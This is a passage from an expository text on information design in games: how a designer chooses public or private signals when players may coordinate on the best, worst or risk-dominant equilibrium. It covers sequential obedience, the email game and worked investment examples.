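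After the report, firm A knows that conditions are good and invests whatever firm B does, because even a lone investor gets 2 − 1 = 1. Firm A gets this report 30 percent of the time, so firm B would invest alone at most 70 percent of the time. The average state is 0.8, and investing alone costs a firm 1, so firm B expects at least 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 from investing and therefore invests. When firm A hears nothing, it believes conditions are good with probability 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Since firm B invests, firm A expects about 3 × 0.43 − 1 = 0.29 from investing, so it invests too. Joint investment is the only equilibrium, and the designer gets 2 for certain.

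If the designer replaces each message with the action it leads to, firm A always hears "invest", because it invests after either message, and so does firm B. The recommendation never varies, so it conveys no information and both firms' beliefs stay at 0.6. Obeying is an equilibrium, as the proof guarantees. But a firm that expects the other to refuse gets 3 × 0.6 − 2 = −0.2 by investing, so joint refusal is also an equilibrium, and the designer's worst case falls from 2 to 0.

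Bergemann and Morris state the difference formally. Let $C$ be a communication rule, $E(C)$ the set of equilibria it leaves, and $V$ the designer's expected payoff. The revelation argument proves that

$$\max_C\ \max_{b\in E(C)} V(C,b)\;=\;\max_{\sigma\ \text{obedient}} V(\sigma).$$

The pessimistic designer instead maximises $\min_{b\in E(C)}V(C,b)$, and obedient recommendations no longer describe what they can achieve. For an outcome to occur in every equilibrium, it must satisfy a stronger condition, which Morris, Oyama and Takahashi call sequential obedience.

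In some applications, the best-equilibrium rule makes the design problem trivial. Bergemann and Morris give the example of a regulator who wants to prevent bank runs. If the regulator could choose the equilibrium, it could prevent every inefficient run by making the payoffs common knowledge and selecting the equilibrium without a run. Models of stress tests therefore assume the worst equilibrium.

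### Announcing an equilibrium in public

Zhou and colleagues apply the recommender argument to public signals. After each signal, a social planner recommends the lowest-cost equilibrium. Unlike Aumann's mediator, this planner keeps nothing private, so every player can know the whole assignment.

The argument has some force because a congestion game can have exponentially many equilibria, and it is hard to see how a large group of drivers would find the best one unaided. An announcement gives them a common point of reference. It is also self-enforcing, because a driver who expects the others to comply has no reason to deviate.

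A player may need to be almost certain that the others will comply before following a recommendation. In the two-driver example, suppose the third road costs 1.19 and driver 2 has been told to take it. After the 80 percent signal, the named road costs driver 2 an expected 1.2 if driver 1 is there and 0.4 if not. If driver 2 thinks there is a chance *d* that driver 1 will be elsewhere, the expected cost of switching to the named road is 1.2 − 0.8*d*, so driver 2 prefers to switch once *d* exceeds 1.25 percent. The same calculation for less accurate signals gives the following.

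| Accuracy of the signal | Total cost if both comply | Doubt at which driver 2 stops complying |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 1.59 | 1.25 percent |
| 78 percent | 1.63 | about 4 percent |
| 70 percent | 1.79 | about 16 percent |

Driver 1 has almost no reason to disobey, since the named road is the better choice unless driver 2 is nearly certain to be on it. The driver with the worse role has more reason to disobey. A designer can make that driver's compliance more robust by giving less accurate information, but this raises the total cost.

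In the investment game, a firm that thinks the other will disobey with probability *d* expects 3*m* − 1 − *d* from investing, so it obeys if the belief *m* is at least (1 + *d*)/3. From a low prior $m_0$, the best public signal is then worth

$$\frac{6\,m_0}{1+d}.$$

When $d = 0$, meaning no doubt, this is the best-equilibrium value of $6m_0$, and when $d = 1$ it is the worst-equilibrium value of $3m_0$. At a prior of 0.2, a designer who allows for 10 percent doubt expects about 1.09 instead of 1.2. This seems a small loss in exchange for protection, but under the best-equilibrium rule the designer has no reason to accept it.

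### Why would the players believe it?

Aumann acknowledged a weakness in equilibrium reasoning. Player 1 plays their part only if they believe player 2 will, which is justified only if player 2 believes player 1 will, and so on. Aumann wrote that many people will find this circular: "consistent, perhaps, but hardly compelling". An announcement gives the players a starting point outside this circle, but it works only if they expect each other to act on it. The recommender argument assumes this expectation. If each firm expects the other to disregard the recommendation and stay out, then staying out is the best reply at a belief of 0.6, even though both firms heard the same announcement and each knows the other did.

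The designer's commitment fixes only what each signal means, so it does not determine which equilibrium people play. People may well follow a public recommendation more often than this reasoning suggests, and experiments can test whether they do.

The players may already have a *focal point*, an equilibrium that each expects because of habit, history or some obvious feature of the situation. Two firms that have refused every joint project for ten years have reason to expect another refusal, and a regulator's announcement has to overcome that expectation. If past play leads the players to expect the designer's equilibrium, they hardly need the recommendation.

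Players can distrust the designer in two ways. They may doubt that the designer is running the published scheme, in which case the signal no longer moves their beliefs as intended. Or they may accept the information but doubt the advice. Firms in the investment game have some reason to doubt the advice, because the designer earns 1 for each firm that invests, whatever happens to the project. The more the designer exploits the best-equilibrium rule, the less reason the firms have to follow its advice. Under this rule the designer raises their belief only to 1/3, where each firm's expected payoff from joint investment is 0. A firm that obeys therefore gains nothing if the other also obeys and loses 1 if it does not.

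Correlated equilibrium also assumes that the players agree on how the mediator draws the suggestions. Aumann shows why this assumption matters with a zero-sum game in which sensible play gives a payoff of 1 to one player and −1 to the other. If the players assign different probabilities to the same suggestions, following them can be optimal for both while each expects a payoff of 3.

Players can trust the designer completely and still disagree about which equilibrium they want. In the battle of the sexes, two players each get 0 unless they make the same choice. Matching on one choice gives them 2 and 1, and matching on the other gives them 1 and 2. Aumann's solution is a fair coin toss that both observe, which gives each an expected 1.5. The loser of the toss still complies because 1 is better than 0, but only if the loser expects the winner to stick to the result. A loser with a reputation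 for stubbornness might expect the winner to give in instead. Private suggestions avoid some of this difficulty. In Aumann's chicken example, a player told to yield does not know whether the other has also been told to yield, so neither player can be sure of having the worse role.

The problem is more serious when the players agree with each other and disagree with the designer. Suppose a regulator wants the two firms to stay out of the project. At a belief of 0.6, joint refusal is an equilibrium, so a recommendation to refuse satisfies obedience, and the best-equilibrium rule lets the regulator count on it. Yet both firms would get 0.8 from investing together and 0 from refusing. Obedience only considers deviations by one player at a time, so a single phone call between the firms might defeat the recommendation. The recommender argument is much more convincing for a planner who minimises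 the players' own total cost, as in Zhou and colleagues, though one player may still have to accept a bad role.

### The judge's tie, and ties that matter

A single listener has no one else's behaviour to predict, so the selection rule matters only when the listener is indifferent between actions. Kamenica and Gentzkow break such ties in the sender's favour, on the grounds that this simplifies the notation and gives a useful benchmark. In their example, the prosecutor loses almost nothing if the judge breaks the tie the other way.

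Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024), in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, ask when this is true in general. Their model makes no assumption about how the listener breaks ties, but requires the sender to choose the best signal given the listener's tie-breaking. The sender's possible equilibrium payoffs form an interval. The highest is the concave envelope of the sender's payoff with favourable tie-breaking, and the lowest is the envelope with unfavourable tie-breaking, both evaluated at the prior. Tie-breaking does not affect the sender's equilibrium payoff when these two values are equal.

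The best-case and worst-case values do not always agree. In one example, the judge can acquit or impose either a life sentence or the death penalty. She regards the two sentences as equally just for a guilty defendant. The prosecutor gets 1 from a life sentence, 0 from an acquittal and −1 from the death penalty, which he considers immoral. The prior probability of guilt is 0.25. If the judge breaks ties in the prosecutor's favour, his best signal raises her belief in guilt to 0.5 half the time and gives him an expected payoff of 0.5. If she breaks ties against him, the same signal gives him −0.5, and his best policy is to reveal nothing and get 0. Raising her belief to 0.51 would not help, because she is indifferent between the two sentences at every belief.

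Lipnowski and colleagues show that such cases are exceptional. They assume that there are finitely many states or actions and that every state has positive prior probability. The sender's payoff is then unique if every action that is ever optimal for the listener is her only optimal action at some belief. Both sentences in the example violate this condition because each is optimal only in a tie. With finitely many states and actions, the set of listener payoffs that violate the condition has measure zero.

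The reason is that information can replace favourable tie-breaking. Suppose the sender wants action *a* at a belief where the listener is indifferent. The sender can move that belief slightly towards one where *a* is the listener's only best choice. Expected payoffs are linear in beliefs, so any such move makes *a* strictly best. The adjusted beliefs average to a slightly different prior, but the sender's value changes continuously with the prior, so the loss can be as small as the sender likes.

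This step fails with several players. In the investment game, joint investment is an equilibrium at a belief of 1/3 and the only equilibrium at 0.7. If the belief moves slightly from 1/3 towards 0.7, say to 0.34, joint refusal is still an equilibrium. Investing and staying out are each the unique outcome at some belief, so the game appears to meet the same condition, but the designer's best and worst values at a prior of 1/3 are 2 and 1. Lipnowski and colleagues note that their interval result extends to public signals in games if the designer's possible payoffs at each belief form an interval, for example because the players can also observe a public coin toss. Under this condition, every value from 1 to 2 is consistent with equilibrium, even though the designer chooses the signal optimally.

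An example from Bergemann and Morris shows how the loss grows as players' payoffs depend more on each other's actions. Two firms face equally likely good and bad states. Investing pays 0.55 in the good state and −1 in the bad one, plus a bonus *e* if both invest. With no bonus, neither firm's payoff depends on what the other does. With a bonus of 0.1, the best obedient rule recommends that both firms invest always in the good state and with probability 0.65/0.9, or about 0.72, in the bad one, so on average 1.72 firms invest. But a firm that expected the other to stay out would disobey. If the recommendation is public and obeying it must be the only equilibrium, the probability of recommending investment in the bad state has to stay below 0.55, so less than 1.55 firms invest on average. The gap of 0.17 falls to about 0.08 with a bonus of 0.05, and to zero as the bonus goes to zero.

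Even with one listener, the argument for favourable selection depends partly on the sender's power. Lipnowski and colleagues remark that a sender who can commit fully might plausibly steer others to her favourite equilibrium, but find this less convincing when her commitment is in doubt. They add a small chance that the sender can secretly choose the message after seeing the state. As that chance goes to zero, her lowest equilibrium payoff approaches the lower envelope, at least when she has the same preferences over actions in every state. In the usual case, where the two envelopes agree, slight doubts about her honesty therefore barely reduce her payoff.

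### A favourable selection defended in 2026

Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, study a firm whose headquarters needs a regional manager's advice on how much capacity to build. Only the manager knows local conditions. Headquarters can first commission a public study of future demand, which neither of them knows. The manager wants more capacity than headquarters does, especially when demand is strong, so the study's report changes how far the two disagree and how much the manager can credibly say.

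Sending a message doesn't directly affect the manager's payoff, and nobody can verify what it says. After any report there are usually several equilibria, which differ in how many distinct messages the manager uses. There is always a *babbling* equilibrium, in which the messages mean nothing and headquarters ignores them. Jain and Roy assume that the parties play the equilibrium with the most messages, and give three reasons. Both parties rank the equilibria in the same order and prefer this one. An established criterion also selects it, by ruling out equilibria in which a manager with the worst local conditions would rather reveal them. Finally, their main theorem requires the assumption only after the two reports that the optimal study produces. The theorem still holds if the parties play a less informative equilibrium after any other report, since that would only make the alternatives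 to the optimal study less attractive.

In Jain and Roy's main example, one report leaves the manager with four messages and the other with two. They state that the result fails if the parties babble after those reports. Their formulas also cover the case where the parties babble after every report. The losses below leave out a constant that is the same for every study.

| Study | Loss with the most messages | Loss with babbling |
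|---|---|---|
| No study | 0.0257 | 0.0827 |
| Full disclosure of demand | 0.0243 | 0.0817 |
| Jain and Roy's optimal study | 0.0227 | 0.0823 |

In the babbling equilibrium, the study is useful only as a forecast, so full disclosure becomes the best policy. The choice of study affects the loss much less than the choice of equilibrium does. Within either column, the losses under different studies differ by at most 0.003, while babbling adds nearly 0.06.

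The defence is stronger here than for the two firms, even though they also agree on which equilibrium is better. A firm that invests alone loses money, whereas a manager loses nothing by sending informative messages that headquarters ignores. Headquarters does take a risk, because it will choose the wrong capacity if it acts on meaningless messages.

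## The worst-equilibrium rule with private signals

At a prior of 0.6, the best public signal in the investment game gets about 1.8 firms to invest on average in the worst equilibrium. A private report to firm A gets both firms to invest, because firm B, though it learns nothing about the project, knows that firm A might have its own reason to invest. A designer worried about the worst equilibrium can extend this idea into a chain in which each firm's reason to invest depends on the other's.

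### Beliefs about others' beliefs

A firm's best choice depends on what it believes about conditions, what it believes the other firm believes about them, what it believes the other firm believes about its own belief, and so on without end. Game theorists call all but the first of these beliefs *higher-order beliefs*.

A public signal gives every player the same posterior, and everyone knows this, so the designer has no separate choice to make about higher-order beliefs. Bergemann, Morris and Veiel (2024), in *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures*, point out that when the players' information is perfectly correlated, the possible shared beliefs and their probabilities describe it completely. With private signals, the designer can also influence what each player thinks the others believe.

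*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows how much these higher levels can matter. Two players each choose between a usual action and a new one. The usual action is best in ordinary conditions. In rarer conditions, both players gain if both take the new action, but a player who takes it alone loses more than that gain.

Only player 1 learns the conditions. If they are unusual, player 1's computer automatically emails player 2's computer, which sends back a confirmation. Player 1's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small chance of getting lost, say 1 percent, and the exchange ends when one is lost. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer has sent, and acts.

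Suppose the computers have exchanged twenty messages. Both players know that conditions are unusual, each knows that the other knows, and so on for many levels. Yet in any equilibrium where player 1 takes the usual action in ordinary conditions, neither player ever takes the new action.

If player 2 has received no message, player 2 takes the usual action, because ordinary conditions are a more likely explanation than a lost message. If player 1 has sent one message and received no reply, either the message was lost, with probability 1 percent, or the reply was, with probability 0.99 percent. The chance that player 2 received nothing is therefore 1/1.99, or slightly over half. Since the loss from acting alone exceeds the gain from acting together, player 1 also takes the usual action. The same calculation then applies to a player 2 who has received exactly one message, and to every later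 stage.

The players lack *approximate common knowledge* that conditions are unusual, which would require everyone to believe this with probability close to 1, everyone to believe with probability close to 1 that everyone does, and so on forever. Bergemann, Morris and Veiel prove that two information structures produce similar equilibrium outcomes in every game exactly when the players are very likely to have approximate common knowledge that their beliefs under the two are similar.

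In Rubinstein's game, a player who has received no messages acts cautiously, and this leads even players who have received many messages to act cautiously too. The designer of an investment game can use the same mechanism to spread investment among players.

### A chain of reasons to invest

In the investment game of Mathevet, Perego and Taneva, a firm with belief *m* that conditions are good expects 3*m* − 1 from investing if the other firm invests and 3*m* − 2 if it does not. If the prior is 0.52 and the designer reveals nothing, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm invests.

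Suppose instead that the designer privately sends firm A one of two reports, each with probability 1/2. A strong report raises firm A's belief to 0.69, and a weak one lowers it to 0.35. Firm B receives no report, and both firms know the arrangement.

| | Belief that conditions are good | What the firm can count on | Lowest expected payoff from investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A, strong report | 0.69 | nothing | 3 × 0.69 − 2 = 0.07 |
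| Firm B | 0.52 | firm A invests at least half the time | 3 × 0.52 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.06 |
| Firm A, weak report | 0.35 | firm B invests | 3 × 0.35 − 1 = 0.05 |

After a strong report, firm A invests whatever firm B does. Firm B knows this, so it invests too. Firm A expects this and invests even after a weak report. Joint investment is therefore the only equilibrium, pure or mixed, and the designer gets the full 2.

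The weak report must be secret from firm B. If firm B also saw it, both firms would hold a belief of 0.35, and joint refusal would again be an equilibrium.

Mathevet and colleagues built such a chain for the game. One *type* of a firm (a firm that has received a particular signal) invests based on its own belief, and the next type invests because it expects the first to invest. Morris and colleagues note that the design needs at most three types of each firm.

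Such a chain can make both firms invest for certain at any belief above 1/2, but no lower. Whichever signals the firms receive, one of them settles on investing no later in the chain than the other. That firm cannot count on company, so its reasoning has to allow for a payoff of θ − 1. The other firm can count on θ at best. If both always invest, these payoffs must have a positive total on average:

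$$(3m-2)+(3m-1)=6m-3>0,\quad\text{so } m>\tfrac12.$$

Under the best-equilibrium rule, each firm can count on the other to join it, and the threshold is 1/3. Under the worst-equilibrium rule with public signals, neither firm can count on the other, and the threshold rises to 2/3. Private signals lower it to 1/2, halfway between the two.

### Splitting the problem into two steps

At a prior of 0.2, no chain can make both firms always invest. In such cases, the designer can use Mathevet and colleagues' general method to combine public and private information.

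A signaling scheme may divide the possible situations into groups, such that it is always common knowledge which group has occurred. A public announcement creates groups in this way, and private signals can then add differences inside each one. The method has a *within* step and a *between* step:

1. For each belief *p*, consider groups that cannot be divided further and in which the average belief is *p*. Find the private signals that give the designer the highest payoff under the chosen selection rule, and call that payoff *w*(*p*).
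2. Split the prior publicly among such groups. The best split gives the concave envelope of *w* at the prior.

In the investment game, *w* reaches 2 just above a belief of 1/2, and the envelope is a straight line from 0 to that point. The upper limit on the designer's payoff in the worst equilibrium is therefore min(4*m*, 2), where *m* is now the prior. At a prior of 0.2, the designer announces bad news about 60 percent of the time and otherwise announces good news, which raises the belief to just above 1/2. After good news, the designer sends firm A a strong or weak report to start the chain.

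| Prior | Best-equilibrium rule | Worst-equilibrium rule, private signals | Worst-equilibrium rule, public signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |

In this game, the best-case value is the same with or without private signals. At even odds, private signals close the gap between the best-case and worst-case values to within an arbitrarily small margin. At lower priors, they close only a third of it.

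The method works for different selection rules because the players always know which group they are in. What would happen in another group does not affect their incentives, so every combination of equilibria in the separate groups is an equilibrium of the whole scheme. The worst equilibrium overall therefore combines the worst equilibrium from each group, and likewise for the best. In either case, the designer's payoff is a weighted average of the group values, and the concave envelope gives the highest such average. Changing the selection rule changes the function *w* but not the between step.

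The method works only if the rule selects an equilibrium in each group separately. It would fail, for example, if the firms played the good equilibrium after one announcement only when the designer had planned a generous policy after a different announcement.

The within step is harder because a full list of higher-order beliefs is infinite. Bergemann, Morris and Veiel show that the designer can approximate any information structure by a *simple* one, in which each player has finitely many types and each of a player's types holds a different belief about the state. The chain above is simple in this sense because firm A's two types have beliefs of 0.69 and 0.35, and firm B has only one type.

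### Sequential obedience

Mathevet and colleagues solve one symmetric two-player game. Morris and colleagues characterise what a designer can achieve in a class of coordination games with any finite number of players and states.

Each player chooses a low or a high action, such as staying out or investing. Let $d_i(S,\theta)$ be player $i$'s gain from choosing high instead of low in state $\theta$ when the set of other players choosing high is $S$. This gain never falls when more players join $S$. The game always has a *smallest equilibrium*, in which every type that chooses high also does so in every other equilibrium. This is the worst equilibrium for a designer who wants players to choose high. *Smallest-equilibrium implementation* means finding signals under which this equilibrium produces the outcome the designer wants.

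Obedience is too weak a test for this, because it lets each player count on everyone else who is supposed to choose high. Morris and colleagues replace it with a condition that uses an imaginary order. Suppose the designer draws a state and an ordered list of players, with known probabilities, and asks everyone on the list to choose high. A player learns that they are on the list but not where. Write $\nu(\gamma,\theta)$ for the probability of list $\gamma$ and state $\theta$, and $S_i(\gamma)$ for the players ahead of $i$. The lists satisfy *sequential obedience* if, for every player $i$ who is ever on one,

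$$\sum_{\theta}\ \sum_{\gamma\,\ni\, i}\nu(\gamma,\theta)\,d_i\big(S_i(\gamma),\theta\big)\;>\;0.$$

A player who is asked to choose high must strictly gain by doing so even if only the players ahead on the list do the same. An outcome satisfies sequential obedience if some set of lists that meets this condition produces it. The players still act at the same time, and the order matters only for checking their incentives.

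Morris and colleagues prove that any outcome that the smallest equilibrium produces under some signaling scheme agrees with the prior and satisfies both obedience and sequential obedience. Conversely, every outcome with these properties can be produced this way by some scheme, provided that all players choose high with positive probability in a state where high is the better action whatever the others do. Replacing ">" by "≥" adds the outcomes that a designer can approach but may not be able to reach exactly.

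### Why the theorem holds

The argument that sequential obedience is necessary starts with a scheme whose smallest equilibrium gives the desired outcome. Suppose every type of every player initially chooses the low action. The players then take turns repeatedly, and at each turn a player's types switch to high if they strictly gain from doing so, given who has already switched. No type ever wants to switch back, because later switches by others only make the high action more attractive. The process therefore converges upward to the smallest equilibrium.

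Each combination of signals gives a list of the players who switched, in the order they switched, and the scheme determines how likely each list is in each state. Every type that switched strictly gained from doing so when counting only on the players who had switched earlier. Averaging these gains over all of a player's types gives a positive number, which is the sequential-obedience inequality. The revelation argument uses a similar average but doesn't keep track of the order.

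Morris and colleagues prove the other direction with a construction adapted from the email game. The designer draws a list of players and, independently, a whole number *n* from 0 upwards, using a distribution so spread out that neighbouring numbers are almost equally likely. Each player on the list privately receives *n* plus their position on it. Players not on the list receive a signal to choose low.

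Suppose a firm receives the number 10. If it is first on the list, *n* is 9 and the other firm has 11. If it is second, *n* is 8 and the other firm has 9. The firm can infer almost nothing about its position from the number, so its beliefs about its position are nearly those in the sequential-obedience inequality. But it knows that a firm ahead of it has a lower number.

To start the chain, the designer departs from the procedure with a small probability in the state where high is dominant, and gives both firms the number 1. This probability is much larger than the probability of any particular *n*, so a firm that receives 1 is almost sure that the state is good and chooses high regardless of the other firm. If all firms with numbers below 10 choose high, a firm with the number 10 can expect the other firm to choose high whenever that firm is ahead of it on the list, and sequential obedience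 makes choosing high worthwhile. The same step works for 11, 12 and every later number.

A counterexample shows why the starting point matters. Suppose three states are equally likely. Investing loses 2 in the bad state and gains 1 in the good state, whatever the other firm does. In the middle state, it gains 2 if the other firm invests and loses 1 if not. The designer wants both firms to invest in the middle state only. This outcome satisfies obedience and sequential obedience, but no scheme can guarantee it. A firm that is supposed to invest must know that the state is the middle one, where it would not invest alone. Since neither firm invests in the good state, no type can start the chain.

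### Two firms with different costs

Morris and colleagues illustrate the theorem with their variant of the investment game, in which investing costs one firm 7 and the other 8. A firm that invests gains 3 if the other firm also invests and 9 if the state is good. The two states are again equally likely, and the designer wants as many firms as possible to invest.

Under the best-equilibrium rule, the designer always recommends that the low-cost firm invest. The designer recommends that the high-cost firm invest whenever the state is good and 80 percent of the time when it is bad. After this recommendation, the high-cost firm believes the state is good with probability 0.5/0.9 = 5/9. Its expected payoff from investing is 9 × 5/9 + 3 − 8 = 0, so it is just willing to invest. The low-cost firm learns nothing about the state, but it expects the high-cost firm to invest 90 percent of the time,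 so its expected payoff from investing is 4.5 + 2.7 − 7 = 0.2. The expected number of investors is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9.

But if each firm expects the other to stay out, investing under the same scheme would give the low-cost firm −2.5 and the high-cost firm −3. Both firms staying out is therefore also an equilibrium, and the scheme's worst-case value is 0.

Under the worst-equilibrium rule, the best outcome is for both firms to invest whenever the state is good and half the time when it is bad. The expected number of investors is then 2 × (0.5 + 0.25) = 1.5. The lists below support this outcome.

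| List | Probability, with the state good | Probability, with the state bad |
|---|---|---|
| Low-cost firm, then high-cost firm | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| High-cost firm, then low-cost firm | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| Nobody | 0 | 1/4 |

A firm on the list believes that the state is good with probability 2/3, so the state contributes 6 to its expected payoff. The low-cost firm expects −1 if it invests alone and 2 if the other firm also invests. It is ahead of the other firm two thirds of the time, so its average payoff is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 2 = 0. The high-cost firm expects −2 if it invests alone and 1 if the other firm also invests. It is ahead one third of the time, so its average payoff is 1/3 × (−2) + 2/3 × 1 = 0.

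Both averages are exactly zero, so the designer can approach 1.5 but not reach it. If both firms invest slightly less often in the bad state, both averages become positive. The low-cost firm comes first twice as often because it loses less by investing alone.

A designer can get close to the ceiling with a short chain. Suppose the low-cost firm receives a strong report, a weak report or "stop", and the high-cost firm receives "go" or "stop".

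| Message to low-cost firm | Message to high-cost firm | Frequency if the state is good | Frequency if the state is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Go | 80 percent | 20 percent |
| Weak | Go | 20 percent | 24 percent |
| Stop | Stop | never | 56 percent |

After a strong report, the low-cost firm believes that the state is good with probability 0.8, so it expects a payoff of 7.2 − 7 = 0.2 even if it invests alone. After "go", the high-cost firm assigns probability 25/36 to the good state and the same probability to the other firm having a strong report, so it expects at least (9 + 3) × 25/36 − 8, or about 0.33. After a weak report, the low-cost firm believes that the state is good with probability only 5/11, but it knows the high-cost firm will invest, so it expects 9 × 5/11 + 3 − 7, or about 0.09. Both firms stay out after "stop" because it reveals that the state is bad. In the only equilibrium,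 the expected number of investors is 2 × 0.72 = 1.44.

Morris and colleagues also solve the public case, in which the thresholds of 5/9 and 7/9 give the values in the first row below.

| Expected number of investors | Best-equilibrium rule | Worst-equilibrium rule (ceiling) |
|---|---|---|
| Public signals only | 1.8 | 9/7, or about 1.29 |
| Private signals allowed | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Making signals private gains the pessimist about 0.21 investors and the optimist 0.1. The optimist uses privacy to get extra investment from the low-cost firm alone, while the pessimist uses it to give each firm a reason to expect the other to invest.

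### Why the firms act alike only in the worst case

In the worst-case optimum, the firms always make the same choice despite their different costs, whereas in the best-case optimum, the low-cost firm invests alone in a tenth of cases. The difference comes from how the designer can use each firm's willingness to invest.

Under the best-equilibrium rule, each firm has its own obedience condition, which requires its expected gain from investing in the good state to cover its expected loss from investing in the bad state. When both firms invest in the good state, the low-cost firm gains 5 and the high-cost firm gains 4. That state occurs half of the time, so their expected gains are 2.5 and 2. When both invest in the bad state, they lose 4 and 5 respectively. The high-cost firm's condition therefore holds only if the probability that the state is bad and both firms invest is at most 2/5.

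By then the low-cost firm has spent only 1.6 of its 2.5. It cannot pass the remaining 0.9 to the other firm, so the designer has the low-cost firm invest alone in the last tenth of cases, which costs another 0.7.

Under the worst-equilibrium rule, the designer can combine the two firms' budgets into one by choosing how often each firm is ahead on the list. The firm behind can count on the bonus of 3, but the firm ahead cannot, so putting the low-cost firm ahead more often uses its slack to help the high-cost firm.

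In the good state, joint investment adds 2 + 4 = 6 to this common budget, or 5 + 1 = 6 in the other order. Since the good state has probability 1/2, the budget is 3. In the bad state, joint investment subtracts 7 + 5 = 12, or 6 per investor, compared with 7 or 8 when one firm invests alone. The best use of the budget is therefore joint investment in the bad state, with unconditional probability 3/12 = 1/4. This calculation also proves that no scheme can beat 1.5, because sequential obedience for both firms requires the common budget to balance.

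Morris and colleagues prove a general version for *potential games*, in which the players' total gain from switching to the high action does not depend on the order in which they switch. If the players are not too different and the designer does not value partial participation too much, then in some worst-case optimum all players take the same action. The designer's problem then resembles persuading a single listener. The designer should recommend the high action in every state where the total gain is positive, then add states where it is negative, starting with those where the loss is smallest relative to the designer's benefit, until the average total gain across the included states is zero.

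In the two-firm example, the argument for identical behaviour requires that the firms' costs differ by at most 3, the size of the bonus for investing together. If the costs were 5 and 8.5, joint investment in the bad state would use 5.25 of the budget per investor, while investment by the low-cost firm alone would use only 5.

### What the designer has to assume

The worst-equilibrium rule removes the need to trust that players will choose a good equilibrium, but the chain relies on other assumptions about them, including that they carry out every step of the reasoning. Suppose a firm stays out unless it can complete the argument for investing. The table compares the 1.44 scheme with a safe public signal that raises the belief to 0.8 or lowers it to 0.

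| Steps of reasoning that the firms complete | Investors with the private reports | Investors with the public signal |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Two | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| Three or more | 1.44 | 1.25 |

The advantage of these private reports comes entirely from the third step, in which the low-cost firm invests after a weak report. A designer who doubts that firms reason this far would do slightly better with the public signal.

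Three steps are enough here because the good state, in which each firm would invest even if the other did not, is common. The general construction can require far more steps. If each value of *n* has a probability of at most 1 in 10,000, a typical player receives a number in the thousands and needs a correspondingly long argument. Morris and colleagues show that such long arguments cannot always be avoided. Suppose that joint refusal is a strict equilibrium in every state except the one where investing is dominant. If the number of signals per player is limited, the investment that the designer can secure falls to almost nothing as that state becomes very rare.

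The players also need a common prior and a shared understanding of the scheme. In the chain at a prior of 0.52, firm B invests because it thinks firm A receives a strong report half the time. If firm B put this chance below 44 percent but kept the same belief about conditions, this argument would no longer justify investing. Firm A would then lose its reason to invest after a weak report.

The advantage of private signals also depends on their staying private. If the low-cost firm in the 1.44 scheme showed its reports to the high-cost firm, the high-cost firm would refuse to invest after a weak report, even if the low-cost firm invested. Only strong reports would lead to investment, and the expected number of investors would fall to 1. Morris and colleagues consider a designer who fears that information may leak between players in the most damaging way, and prove that this designer can do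 no better than with public signals. In their example, the ceiling drops from 1.5 back to 9/7.

The requirement that some state makes the high action dominant for every player is stronger than necessary. It is enough that the players can be ordered so that, for each player, some state makes the high action worthwhile when only the earlier players choose it. If no such order exists, there is a group of players none of whom chooses the high action in the smallest equilibrium, whatever information they receive.

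The remaining assumptions limit which games the theorem covers. With more than two actions, Morris and colleagues show that a version of sequential obedience is still necessary, but they prove it sufficient only in one special case and leave the broader question open. Without complementarities, as in the road game, there may be no smallest equilibrium to analyse. Morris and colleagues can still say when a designer can make everyone always choosing high the only reasonable play, but the condition is stricter. Each player must gain from choosing high when those ahead on the list do so, whatever those further down do.

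## Public signals when the designer cannot choose the equilibrium

The best- and worst-equilibrium rules make opposite assumptions about whether a firm can count on the other to invest. A middle assumption is that each firm thinks the other is equally likely to invest or stay out. In the investment game of Mathevet, Perego and Taneva, the expected payoff from investing is then 3*m* − 1.5 at belief *m*, so a firm invests if *m* is at least 1/2.

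### Choosing the less risky equilibrium

*Risk dominance*, which John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed in 1988, gives the same threshold. A player's *deviation loss* is what the player loses by being the only one to leave an equilibrium. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' deviation losses. A firm loses 3*m* − 1 by leaving joint investment and 2 − 3*m* by leaving joint refusal. Both firms face the same losses, so joint investment is risk dominant when 3*m* − 1 ≥ 2 − 3*m*, or *m* ≥ 1/2.

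*Information Design in Coordination Games with Risk Dominant Equilibrium Selection* (Ebert, Kadane and colleagues, 2020) uses risk dominance as the selection rule. Players follow a recommendation to play the better equilibrium only if, given the information in the signal, that equilibrium is risk dominant or tied.

Suppose the prior is 1/4. A public signal can raise the belief to 1/3 with probability 3/4, to 1/2 with probability 1/2, or to just above 2/3 with probability just under 3/8. Otherwise the belief falls to 0 and nobody invests. The designer again earns 1 per investing firm, and the table compares the three signals under each kind of play.

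| Belief after good news | Firms play the best equilibrium | Firms play the risk-dominant one | Firms play the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| just above 2/3 | about 0.75 | about 0.75 | about 0.75 |

The best public values are therefore 1.5, 1.0 and 0.75. Too much optimism is worse here than too much caution. A designer who plans for the best equilibrium gets nothing if the firms play the risk-dominant one, while a designer who plans for the worst loses only about 0.25.

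For priors up to 1/2, the value under risk dominance is four times the prior. A pessimistic designer can approach this value only with a chain of private reports. The two values agree because both require the sum of the payoffs from investing alone and from investing together to be positive, apart from the tie at zero.

### The pooling rule

With more than two states, the designer must decide which unfavourable states to pool with the favourable ones. In the main model of Ebert and colleagues, a safe action gives a player ℓ whatever the other player does. A risky action gives *r* if both players take it and 0 if only one does. Both *r* and ℓ depend on the state, and *r* is never below ℓ. A player who deviates alone loses *r* − ℓ from the risky equilibrium and ℓ from the safe one. The risky equilibrium is therefore risk dominant when the expected value of *r* is at least twice that of ℓ.

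The optimal rule uses a single tolerance *k*. The designer recommends the risky action in every state where

$$r\ \ge\ 2\ell-k,$$

and makes *k* as large as possible while keeping the average of *r* − 2ℓ across the recommended states at or above zero. In states exactly on the boundary, the designer may have to randomise.

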